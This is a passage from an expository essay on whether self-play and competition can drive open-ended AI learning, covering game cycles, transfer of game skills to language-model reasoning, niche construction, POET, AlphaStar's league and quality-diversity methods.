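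The bound measures how long a learner could keep changing without getting better, not how much there is to learn in Go. The strategies in the cycle are terrible players that use up to 180 moves each on a password and then, in half the cases, lose on purpose. By the same method, tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies, yet most children master it quickly.

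### How many opponents to remember

If strategies do fall into layers, a learner can escape the cycles by remembering enough past opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues consider a memory of fixed size. In each round, training finds a strategy that beats everything in the memory, and this strategy replaces one of the old ones.

A game might have four strategies. Rock, paper and scissors form the lower layer and beat one another in the usual way. The fourth, Best, beats all three.

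| Strategies in memory | Strategies that beat all of them |
|---|---|
| Rock | Paper, Best |
| Paper | Scissors, Best |
| Scissors | Rock, Best |
| Rock and paper | Best |
| Rock, paper and scissors | Best |

With a memory of one, training can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. It could find Best at any point, but it doesn't have to. No strategy beats itself, so once a memory of three holds rock, paper and scissors, none of those three can beat everything in the memory, and training has to move up to Best.

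In this example a memory of two is enough, because no member of the trio beats both of the others. The general theorem guarantees escape if the memory is at least as large as the layer the learner has to leave or, if the learner starts below the widest layer, at least as large as that layer.

For Go, that guarantee is useless to a learner starting at the bottom. If Go had perfect layers, no strategy could beat one in a higher layer, so all $2^{1000}$ strategies in the cycle would have to share a layer. No computer could store that many opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues think that real programs manage with far fewer because they start with stronger strategies. Searching ahead through possible moves, using a suitable network design, or starting from human games rules out most weak strategies, presumably including those that resign on cue.

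Their experiments covered nine games. For eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, they built about 1,000 players per game, mostly by varying how far search programs looked ahead. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training. All nine games had roughly the predicted shape. When the memory was small, training cycled in every game, but above a critical size it reached the strongest strategy in almost all of them. This is decent support for the theory in small games, although players that differ in how far they look ahead are already partly ranked. It is much weaker evidence about Go on a full board.

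Designers can also stop the circling without storing many opponents. In *GARIP* (2026), a method that used a running average as a moving reference point spiralled in to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

All these remedies make training settle down, which is what an engineer usually wants, but this both helps and hurts the argument about open-ended intelligence. Once Best is in the memory, nothing can beat it, so the contest produces no new problems.

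### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They used over a billion records from two chess websites, Lichess and FICS, sampling 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. For every pair of bands, they took the average result with each colour. Then they counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles passing through each band.

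The cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most of the players were, and became rarer towards both ends of the rating scale. A second measure, based on Nash equilibria, peaked in the same range. When the researchers ran the memory experiment on these data, training converged with 50 or more remembered bands. They suggest that players get stuck at middling ratings because so many counter-strategies exist there, and that learning a wider range of openings might help.

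I would not lean on the narrow ends of this picture.

Where Sanjaya and colleagues had no games between two rating bands, they used the result predicted from the players' ratings. Such predictions can't contain cycles, and games are scarcest at very high and very low ratings, so the method probably removes some cycles there. Each band also averages over thousands of people with different styles, which could hide cycles at any level.

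### How much room a game leaves

A finite game has a finite number of strategies, so if each new strategy has to beat all the earlier ones, none can appear twice and the supply must eventually run out. In this sense, the claim that two-player zero-sum competition stagnates is correct, but how long that takes matters a great deal. Tic-tac-toe runs out almost at once. Chess has taken decades, and strong programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that computer tournaments start them from unbalanced openings, which suggests that they are fairly close to the game's ceiling.

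Go seems to have more room for new problems. KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the adversary that beats KataGo. This cycle is hard to reconcile with a theory in which cycles fade as play improves. Perhaps Go allows more such cycles among strong players than the theory suggests, or perhaps KataGo was much further from perfect play than its results against people implied. Either way, KataGo still had weaknesses to correct, but its training had stopped finding some of them.

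The same thing happened in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, trained an opponent to exploit each of two programs. The opponent won 25.53% of its games against the program trained by standard self-play, but 8.41% against the one trained with a version of PSRO, which trains each new policy against a mixture of stored ones. Standard self-play had left weaknesses that training against more varied opponents could reduce.

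So a fixed zero-sum reward doesn't by itself explain why self-play stalls in large games, where search seems to fail long before play reaches the ceiling. The ceiling is still a problem for premise 3 of the argument, which requires room for an unlimited number of moves and countermoves. Self-play in Go is also limited to problems about Go, however long it keeps producing new ones.

### Does the skill carry over?

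Training on hide-and-seek helped the agents little on new tasks, even ones that used the same boxes. SPIRAL is a more favourable test of transfer, because a language model can describe its reasoning in words that also apply outside the game.

Liu and colleagues used three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which has a three-card deck and one card per player), and a simple negotiation game over resources. One model played both sides. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its only reward was 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

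| Model | Average score before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A ten-point gain in mathematics is surprising from games this simple. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. Liu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning. It found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of late mathematics solutions, but it found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions.

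Three-card poker contains no algebra or geometry, so the model must have known the mathematics already. Self-play probably strengthened useful habits, such as writing out the cases, that earlier training on text had made possible. That would explain why the last two models, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. It also fits another of Liu and colleagues' results. When they left out a correction for one seat's advantage over the other, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and scores on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

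Later work supports some transfer but makes its size less certain. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on Minerva Math rose from about 24% to 42.3%. On the AMC-23 competition questions, it scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop is about two questions, so it may be noise, but the gap between the two SPIRAL runs is harder to explain that way.

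Feng and colleagues point out that a reward for winning gives equal credit to any reasoning that wins. A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen or by calculating expected values, but only the second skill is useful elsewhere. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning, gave more weight to games in which it was abstract, and added a bonus for reasoning that developed from turn to turn. Their model beat their own SPIRAL run on eight of nine tests and reached 60% on AMC-23. The improvement came from adding a judgement about good reasoning to the reward, so it is evidence that a reward for winning alone was incomplete.

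Adding search can also enrich the training. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that search-guided self-play raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6 and improved play in unfamiliar games.

A model can also play well with only a shallow grasp of the game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models on tic-tac-toe positions with known best moves, without self-play. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn as a grid of characters instead of described in words. On boards that were rotations or reflections of one another, the models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. The network clearly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, but not forks (double threats) or symmetries. Self-play might produce a deeper grasp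 of the game, but a high score wouldn't be enough to prove it.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to SPIRAL. Its researchers first trained four models to imitate a larger model's self-play on SPIRAL's three games, then trained them further with SPIRAL's self-play method. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 60.6, and self-play added 1.9 points. For the other three models, self-play added 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points. Imitation may have left little for self-play to add, but this can't fully explain the small gains, because Mistral-Nemo had gained nothing from imitation and self-play still added only 0.2 points.

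In the same study, a language model wrote 26 new zero-sum games, and programs checked that they worked as described. With the amount of play held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after imitation training on 4 families of games and 63.5 after training on 23. With all 29 families, increasing the training data from a small sample to about 1,000 recorded games raised the average from 57.0 to 62.3, and further games added almost nothing. Self-play on the new games, using a method designed for many games at once, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. These models improved more from new contests than from further rounds of the old ones, but the new contests came from a language model working within templates that people had written, not from competition between the players.

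## Does it matter that the world is simulated and its rules are fixed?

Before self-play training starts, programmers decide what objects exist in the simulated world, how they move and what an agent can do with them. Nature has fixed rules too. Chemistry works the same way now as it did before life began, so fixed rules can't by themselves stop a process from producing new things. Two differences look more important. Chemistry lets organisms make substances and bodies that never existed before, whereas agents can't turn a simulated box into anything else. Organisms also often leave lasting changes in their surroundings for their descendants, while most simulators reset the world after every game.

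### How organisms change the selection on themselves

Organisms alter the natural selection acting on themselves and others through their metabolism, activities and choices. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) call this niche construction in their book *Niche Construction*. A change must last to affect evolution. A spider's web may not survive the day, but spiders inherit genes for building another, so there is nearly always a web around. Some African spiders have evolved to build dummy spiders in their webs, probably to distract birds.

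In other cases the altered surroundings persist, so descendants inherit an environment that earlier organisms changed, along with the selection pressures it creates. Odling-Smee and colleagues call this ecological inheritance and compare it to inheriting property. Unlike genes, it can pass between unrelated organisms.

The largest example of organisms changing their environment is the oxygen that early photosynthesising bacteria released. It built up to 21% of the atmosphere over billions of years, an effect no single generation of bacteria could have had. Many organisms evolved enzymes to protect their cells from oxygen, as well as ways to use it.

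The biologist Richard Lewontin expressed the idea in equations, which Odling-Smee and colleagues reproduce. Let $O$ be the state of the organisms and $E$ the state of their environment. In the picture he was criticising, organisms respond to an environment that changes for its own reasons:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E)$$

With niche construction, the second equation becomes

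$$\frac{dE}{dt} = g(O, E)$$

so each side now helps to determine how the other changes.

Biologists disagree about how much this adds to standard theory. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) sets out the dispute between Laland and four sceptics. All five accept that organisms change their environments in ways that matter for evolution, and that biologists studied many such cases before the term "niche construction" existed. The sceptics count only natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration as evolutionary processes, because only these change gene frequencies. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults. The sceptics say that farming changed the environment and ordinary selection then spread the ability, as it would spread a useful trait after a change of climate.

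Laland replies that organisms, unlike the weather, change their environment in consistent directions. In models with this kind of feedback, a population can respond late to selection, or keep evolving in the same direction after selection has stopped. The sceptics want a prediction that standard theory couldn't accommodate, and they don't think anyone has made one. Which side is right hardly matters for a comparison with self-play, because both accept that $E$ depends on $O$.

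### A world that resets

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, each episode began with a new layout and without any shelter built in the previous episode, so only the agents' weights carried over.

The shelters still affected later training, much as webs affect the evolution of spiders. Hiders rebuilt them episode after episode, so seekers had a lasting reason to learn about ramps. But the simulation lacked ecological inheritance. Nothing in it could take longer than one episode to make, and nothing could build up as oxygen did. Leaf-cutter ants, by contrast, can dig a nest of about a thousand chambers and bring up some 40 tonnes of soil, because each worker starts from what the others have already dug.

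Leaving out the reset wouldn't be enough. Agents could leave the same boxes and ramps in a new arrangement, but they could never leave behind a new material. They could also spoil the world for learning. If the hiders permanently locked every box and ramp inside a sealed shelter, later seekers would have nothing to work with. The sceptics similarly point out that niche construction in nature can lower fitness as well as raise it. Resets are also useful to designers because they let the simulator keep supplying new layouts.

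The hide-and-seek agents could move, grab and lock, and no amount of training would give them a fourth action, whereas evolution has produced wings, hands and venom glands. But a short list of actions isn't always restrictive. A computer with a handful of basic instructions can run any program if it has enough memory to store intermediate results. In a simulated world, the equivalent of that memory would be a place where agents could leave their work and build on it, which hide-and-seek didn't have.

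### Do rivals supply the complexity?

If other animals cause most of the difficulty in an animal's life, a crude simulated world might be good enough to evolve intelligence, because the agents would make life difficult for one another. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "Almost all the actual complexity comes from other organisms," he said, and a simulation of evolution already includes those. He granted that the physical world is extremely complicated. But he didn't think human intelligence depended on details such as how materials break, and he expected an arbitrary complicated rule for breakage to work about as well as real chemistry. The details would start to matter once people built technology that relied on them, and by then intelligence would already have evolved.

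Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, had taken the opposite view there. He was discussing Jeff Clune's proposal to have algorithms generate training environments as well as agents. Shah thought the real world's complexity had been "quite crucial" and that simulating enough of it would be very difficult. His intuition was that Neural MMO, a simulated world in which many agents compete to survive, was nowhere near complex enough. When a reader brought up Christiano's argument, Shah said he knew it and disagreed, but hadn't written up his reasons.

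Another reader doubted that complexity would be expensive. One person wrote the core of the game Minecraft in his spare time over two years. The reader thought a small team with $10–100 million could build a virtual world as complex as the one our ancestors lived in. Perhaps it could, but we can't tell from the price whether it would be the right kind of complexity.

The hide-and-seek results partly support both sides. Having a rival wasn't sufficient, since one hider and one seeker got through all the stages only when there were random walls. But random walls are very easy to add. The last two stages also grew out of box surfing, which works only because the simulated physics is unrealistic. The agents needed some physical complications to exploit, but these didn't have to be realistic, which is roughly what Christiano's view would predict.

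Oxygen is a harder case for Christiano. The bacteria that released it were "other organisms", but they changed conditions for everything else through chemistry, and would have had no such effect in a world without it. Christiano was also discussing how to reach human-level intelligence, whereas an argument for growth without limit has to cover what happens afterwards. By his own account, the physical details matter from that point on.

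### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo put the problem more generally. He considered a network that would be generally intelligent if its weights had the right values, and a method for training it. He asked how much better a generally intelligent agent would do in a given environment than a narrow specialist. He also asked whether training could reach general intelligence through small improvements in score, or would get stuck at some narrow skill. An environment could strongly reward general intelligence and still give training no way to reach it.

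The easy paths hypothesis, as Ngo called it, is that many environments offer both the reward and the route. The hard paths hypothesis is that few do, even among complicated collections of tasks, and that designers will have to get particular features right.

Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously, mainly because of the history of AI. Researchers had thought that chess, Go and StarCraft would require general intelligence, but each time they got a program that was good at one game. He also imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, without any added weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. He expected most species to gain some narrow abilities but never reach advanced mathematics, because many are too solitary for language to be very useful and many can't handle complex tools. He listed features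 of human ancestry that may have helped, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If our ancestors needed most of these together, a designer would have to get many conditions right.

This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment, and Ngo said he was very uncertain. He also thought our own existence was only weak evidence for easy paths, since only beings whose environment produced intelligence can ask the question. Still, his condition that bodies stay fixed makes the thought experiment a good match for self-play, where an agent's controls usually stay the same throughout training.

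One commenter objected that environments weren't what was holding AI back. The lack of a program that implemented the rules had never held up progress on Go, and existing methods still handled some Atari games badly. Ngo replied that this was the wrong test, because researchers might make much more progress towards general intelligence with different environments, whatever happened on the old ones. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. He conceded that the claim was much weaker as a description of 2020 than as a prediction about later decades.

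GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already shifted the views of several participants. It learned by predicting text, with no rivals and no simulated world, yet could do a wide range of things. Shah said that hard paths had been one of the main reasons he expected general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3 made him more inclined to think that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and he shortened his forecast. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, though he still found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before it produced good reasoning. Another commenter thought that text was already a good enough environment and that GPT-3 was limited by its design.

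Language models have improved greatly since then, but developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning to text prediction, so Ngo's narrower doubt about language alone is hard to settle. The models' success supports the easy paths hypothesis more than the case for competition, because they learn from text that people left in the world, as bacteria left oxygen. A self-play simulation that starts with bare ground and a few boxes contains nothing similar.

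### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

Some researchers have tried to make the world change during training. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that competition over a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will never produce a machine that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They think the environment must also change, and eventually the reward. They don't test this claim directly. Language models trained first on the fixed task of predicting text can now do both, but they aren't a clean counterexample because people wrote the text.

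POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. It starts with one walker on flat ground and builds up a collection of up to 20 courses, each with its own walker. It then repeats three operations:

1. *Change the courses.* POET makes randomly altered copies of courses on which the walker scores at least 200. It rejects a copy if the walker would score below 50 or above 300 on it, since such a course is too hard or too easy to learn much from. It gives priority to copies that differ most from earlier courses. When the collection is full, the oldest course drops out.
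2. *Train the walkers.* Each walker practises on its own course. The training method tries 512 slightly different versions of the walker's weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored best.
3. *Try the walkers elsewhere.* POET tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The courses vary in stump height, step height, gap width, number of steps and ground roughness. The designers fixed this list of obstacles and set a maximum for each. They also fixed the walker's body and its reward, which is mainly for moving forward, with a penalty of 100 for falling.

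A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, five times per course. The highest score in any run was 39.6. The new walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

Training walkers on a series of courses that got steadily closer to one of POET's worked better. Given the same amount of training that POET had used, these walkers often managed the easiest of the three difficulty levels but fell well short on the other two. With the third operation switched off, POET itself never solved a course at the highest level.

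One POET run shows why moving walkers between courses helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which worked well enough. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, which few people would think to include in training for flat ground. The copy kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The original walker, given as much training, reached 309 and hardly changed its gait.

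POET fits Lewontin's second equation, because how the courses change depends on how the walkers perform. But the walkers don't build anything, and they affect the courses only through a filter that the designers wrote. They also don't obstruct one another, and compete only to take over courses. POET is therefore good evidence that a changing world can produce skills that direct training doesn't, but it provides little evidence about whether rivalry can do the same.

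The designers acknowledged that their system could "max out". Once the gaps and stumps reach their limits, the system can't make harder courses, and some gaps would always be too wide for this body to jump.

### Removing the limit on terrain

The next version, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), replaces the fixed list of obstacles with small neural networks that generate terrain from coordinates. POET alters these networks instead of a list of heights and widths, so the terrain can keep getting more intricate.

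The original POET judged how new a course was by comparing measurements such as stump height, but terrain of any shape has no set list of measurements to compare. The new method instead compares how the walkers rank on each course. Every walker, past or present, tries the course. POET caps extreme scores at both ends, replaces the scores with ranks, and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of rescaled ranks, and a course counts as new if it is far, on average, from its five nearest neighbours.

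Suppose there are three walkers, and one of them walks with a leg raised. That wastes energy on flat ground but clears high stumps.

| Course | Fast walker | Average walker | Raised-leg walker | Distance from flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gentle hills that slow all three | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The hills may look different from flat ground, but the same walkers do best on both, so the hills don't count as new. The stumps do count as new because they reverse the walkers' ranking. This measure requires no knowledge of stumps or walking, so designers could use it in almost any simulated world. But it depends on which walkers already exist, so a course that poses a new kind of problem can go unnoticed if no current walker happens to have an advantage on it.

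Wang and colleagues report that the new version produced a wide range of courses and behaviours, including many courses that other methods couldn't solve, and they call it the most open-ended demonstration by an algorithm up to that time. They also write that innovation will eventually stop if the domain is limited, however good the algorithm is. Their own domain was still walking, so however much new terrain the walker was given, its only task was to get across.

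### New games and new rules

DeepMind's XLand (2021) combined changing worlds with other players. It generates three-dimensional landscapes and games, some of them competitive, while the physics and the agents' controls stay the same. Earlier agents had usually learned each game separately. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the project made progress on the harder problem of getting agents to play games they have never seen. This ability is broader than anything the hide-and-seek agents achieved, though the new games come from the same generator as the training games.

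Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) argue in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* that the main shortcoming of both POET and XLand is that they learn to deal with variation inside one environment or one family of generated games, but don't carry abilities between fundamentally different kinds of world. An agent may reuse a whole skill in a similar situation, but it doesn't necessarily break the skill into parts it could recombine. They suggest training networks to predict the next "primitive", a small reusable step such as comparing two things or checking a result. If they are right, a better supply of worlds won't be enough, and the learner will have to change too.

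More recently, researchers have tried to generate the rules themselves, mostly for language models that act through software tools. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish this from two kinds of variety that are easier to produce. Recording more attempts at booking a flight on one website gives an agent more experience of the same task. Asking it to book a hotel there gives it a new task. Changing which commands it has, or what they do, gives it a new environment. They count new goals and new starting conditions as new tasks, so the random walls of hide-and-seek probably count as new tasks too, and arguably so does POET's terrain.

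They also propose a test for whether two environments $E$ and $E'$ really differ from an agent's point of view:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of what an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps, $\Pi$ is a set of policies used as probes, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The value $d$ is the largest difference that any of the probes can reveal. If it is zero, the new code has not produced a world that these probes can distinguish from the old one. A positive value may reflect only a superficial change. Repainting every wall, for example, would change what the agent observes and so could make $d$ large, but it would not affect Enhanced POET's ranking unless the paint helped some agents more than others.

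Researchers produce such environments in two main ways. One is to generate them as programs, which makes the environments easier to control and an agent's success easier to check. EnvScaler does this by varying the tools available to an agent and the rules for using them. AutoEnv generates environments with different rules to measure how well agents carry their abilities from one to another. The other way is to train a network to simulate a world, which allows more variety but makes it harder to be sure that the world behaves consistently. In both cases, people still design the generator and decide how to check whether its output is valid.

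Zhang and colleagues say that the performance of today's language agents often collapses when the rules change, and they argue that agents need to train under many sets of rules. They don't test this, but the GameSmith results are some evidence in favour of such training, since training on more kinds of game raised scores on other tests.

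## What stands in for species and extinction, and why does variety shrink?

A varied world is less useful if all the agents in it end up doing the same thing. Several natural processes keep species different from one another. The simplest kind of self-play has none of these processes, but designers have built substitutes for most.

### How species stay different

Two populations are usually considered separate species if they don't interbreed. This reproductive isolation often begins when a barrier such as a river or mountain range splits a population. Each half collects its own mutations, and eventually the two can't produce healthy young together even if they meet again. Genes then no longer spread from one to the other, so each can adapt to its own way of life without a steady inflow of genes suited to a different one.

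A species' niche is the resources it uses and the conditions it lives in. If two species live on the same limited food in the same way, the slightly better competitor tends to drive out the other. Species that coexist therefore usually differ in what, where or when they eat.

Within a species, variety can last if rarity is an advantage. Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. Male side-blotched lizards in California, for example, come in three kinds that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones. Blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, which look like females and sneak into the large territories of the orange-throated males. When one kind becomes common, the kind that beats it spreads, so all three persist. (Frequency dependence can also reduce variety.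 A warning colour works best when it is common enough for predators to have learned it, so selection removes rare colours.)

Extinction destroys variety, because a species' adaptations are lost with it. But it also frees resources for other species. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except the birds. Mammals, most of which had been small, then evolved to fill many of the roles that large dinosaurs had left empty.

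### What one set of weights lacks

In the simplest self-play, every game changes the same weights, so nothing isolates an unfinished strategy from the rest of the policy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a video game in which players build armies. Once a program fights well with ground units, its first attempts to use aircraft lose games, so training discourages aircraft long before the program could learn to use them well. A separate lineage of aircraft players might have got through this stage by competing with one another.

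There is also only one niche, because a single reward ranks everything the policy does. Something like frequency dependence does occur, since paper earns more reward when the policy plays rock too often. But then the whole policy moves towards paper, and no separate line of rock players survives, so the network has to relearn rock when it becomes useful again.

This kind of forgetting is the closest thing to extinction in self-play, but it doesn't free a niche for another lineage, because there is no other lineage. Unlike natural extinction, it can also be reversed if designers save old weights and load them later.

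### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used both separate lineages and saved copies. Each player in StarCraft controls one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve networks at once and gave them three kinds of job:

- Three main agents, one for each race, had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players of every kind, and 15% against old opponents that still gave them trouble.
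- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When one of them could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, it saved a copy of itself and started again.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, so they played against all past players. After saving a copy, each had a 25% chance of starting again.

The main agents saved copies regularly too. The copies never changed, and over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

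The league matched an agent more often with past players that it struggled to beat. If the agent beat an opponent with probability $x$, the league chose that opponent with probability proportional to $(1 - x)^p$, where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose $p = 2$ and an agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. A strategy that only one player in the league uses can therefore take up much of an agent's training if it works. If the agent instead played 900 opponents equally often, losing every game to that player would barely affect its overall win rate.

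The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. In smaller tests on one map with one race, the main agents had a rating of 1540 when they trained alone, 1693 with main exploiters and 1824 with league exploiters as well. The whole league scored 6%, 35% and 62% on a measure of how well it resisted exploitation. In another of these tests, main agents that mixed self-play with past opponents had almost the same rating as agents that used self-play alone (1540 and 1519), but their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 71%, compared with 46% for self-play alone.

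The league shows that giving agents different jobs can produce useful rivals, but much of its variety came from people. Every network began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and the main agents got extra reward for following strategies sampled from those games. Without human data, agents in the small test reached a rating of only 149. An exploiter that was reset also returned to the same imitation-trained network, so every new lineage had the same ancestor. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a follow-up from 2023, gives the exploiters specific goals, still chosen by the designers, and reports that they become much better at finding weaknesses.

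### Populations that grow where they do well

In AlphaStar's league, the number of networks in each job stayed the same however well they did. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018) instead let success change the size of a population. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to population growth, which then uses up the gains.

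In their method, a "species" is a group of individuals that share one network. The individuals live on several islands, each of which runs its own copy of a game. After each episode, a species sends more of its members to the islands where they earned more. If the average reward on island $i$ stayed at $\phi_i$, the update rule would settle with a share

$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j/\eta}}$$

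of the species on that island, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the method favours spreading out. For example, if two islands pay 3 and 1 and $\eta = 1$, 88% of the species ends up on the better island. The other 12% stay on the worse one, which keeps a small population there in case conditions change.

Rewards change as islands get crowded. In one of the games, agents start as swimming clam larvae and can settle on the sea floor at any time. A settled clam grows a shell and collects food until step 250, but clams whose shells touch get no food. The best feeding spots are more than ten steps from the start. A lone learner that settles at step $t$ collects food for only $250 - t$ steps, so each step of swimming seems to reduce its food, and it learns to settle immediately. On a crowded island, clams that settle near the start touch shells and get no food, so they have a reason to swim further.

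Leibo and colleagues report that population growth led agents to places and strategies they could not otherwise reach, and that the method was better than self-play at finding ways to divide labour. Crowding works like frequency-dependent selection here because it makes common choices less attractive.

The species themselves are much less like natural ones. The number of species and the total population of each are fixed, so none can die out and no new one can form. Members of a species also share one network, which learns from experience on every island, so living on different islands can't make them diverge, as it did with finches.

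### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods search for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, use to evolve computer programs. The designer chooses a few measurements of behaviour and divides the range of possible results into cells. The method then repeats three steps:

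1. Pick a stored solution at random and change it.
2. Measure how well the new version performs and which cell its behaviour falls into.
3. Store it if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the solution already there.

A mediocre solution can survive for a long time if nothing better behaves in the same way, and its descendants may be excellent in another cell. The cells therefore protect solutions as niches do, but without reproductive isolation, because a descendant can end up in any cell.

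Protecting specialists can also stop a search too early. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which an ordinary win scores 1 and a fourth strategy beats each of the other three by 0.4. The variant of PSRO that ignores weaknesses trains rock only against itself and scissors. Rock scores 0 and 1 against them, which is more in total than the fourth strategy's 0.4 and 0.4, so rock doesn't change. The same happens to paper and scissors, so the search never finds the fourth strategy.

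In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites to evolve both sides of a simulated battle. The two armies took turns evolving against a varied selection of the other side's best controllers. Using a test like Enhanced POET's, they counted a controller as new if its results ranked its opponents in a different order from the results of any controller in the previous generation. About 80% were new at the start and 60% after 20 generations. When they kept only the best controller against each opponent, the share of new controllers fell almost to zero.

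They also tried starting each generation from scratch, without the survivors of earlier ones, and related the result to extinction. This kept about 90% of controllers new throughout, but it did not produce the best controllers or the most varied collection. Restarting seems to encourage novelty but lose accumulated skill, and it might keep finding things that an earlier generation had found and lost.

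In a second contest, the two sides evolved soft robots that wrestled each other. Anne and colleagues later sorted the robots' bodies into five types per side and found that every type had appeared in the first generation. Later generations mostly improved these types. One side lost a type, and no new one replaced it.

### Digital Red Queen

Digital Red Queen, published in January 2026, tests what happens to variety when many separate arms races run in the same world. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors usually share a memory of 8,000 cells. Any warrior can overwrite another's instructions and make it crash, and the last one running wins.

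In each round, the method evolves a new warrior to do well against the winners of all previous rounds, which stay frozen. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, mutates a warrior by rewriting its code in ways that might improve it. MAP-Elites sorts the resulting warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. The warriors still running at each moment share a fixed amount of reward, so if one of two crashes halfway through the battle, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

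Kumar and colleagues began by evolving warriors in single rounds, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior was specialized against its training opponent and could win or draw against only 27.9% of them.

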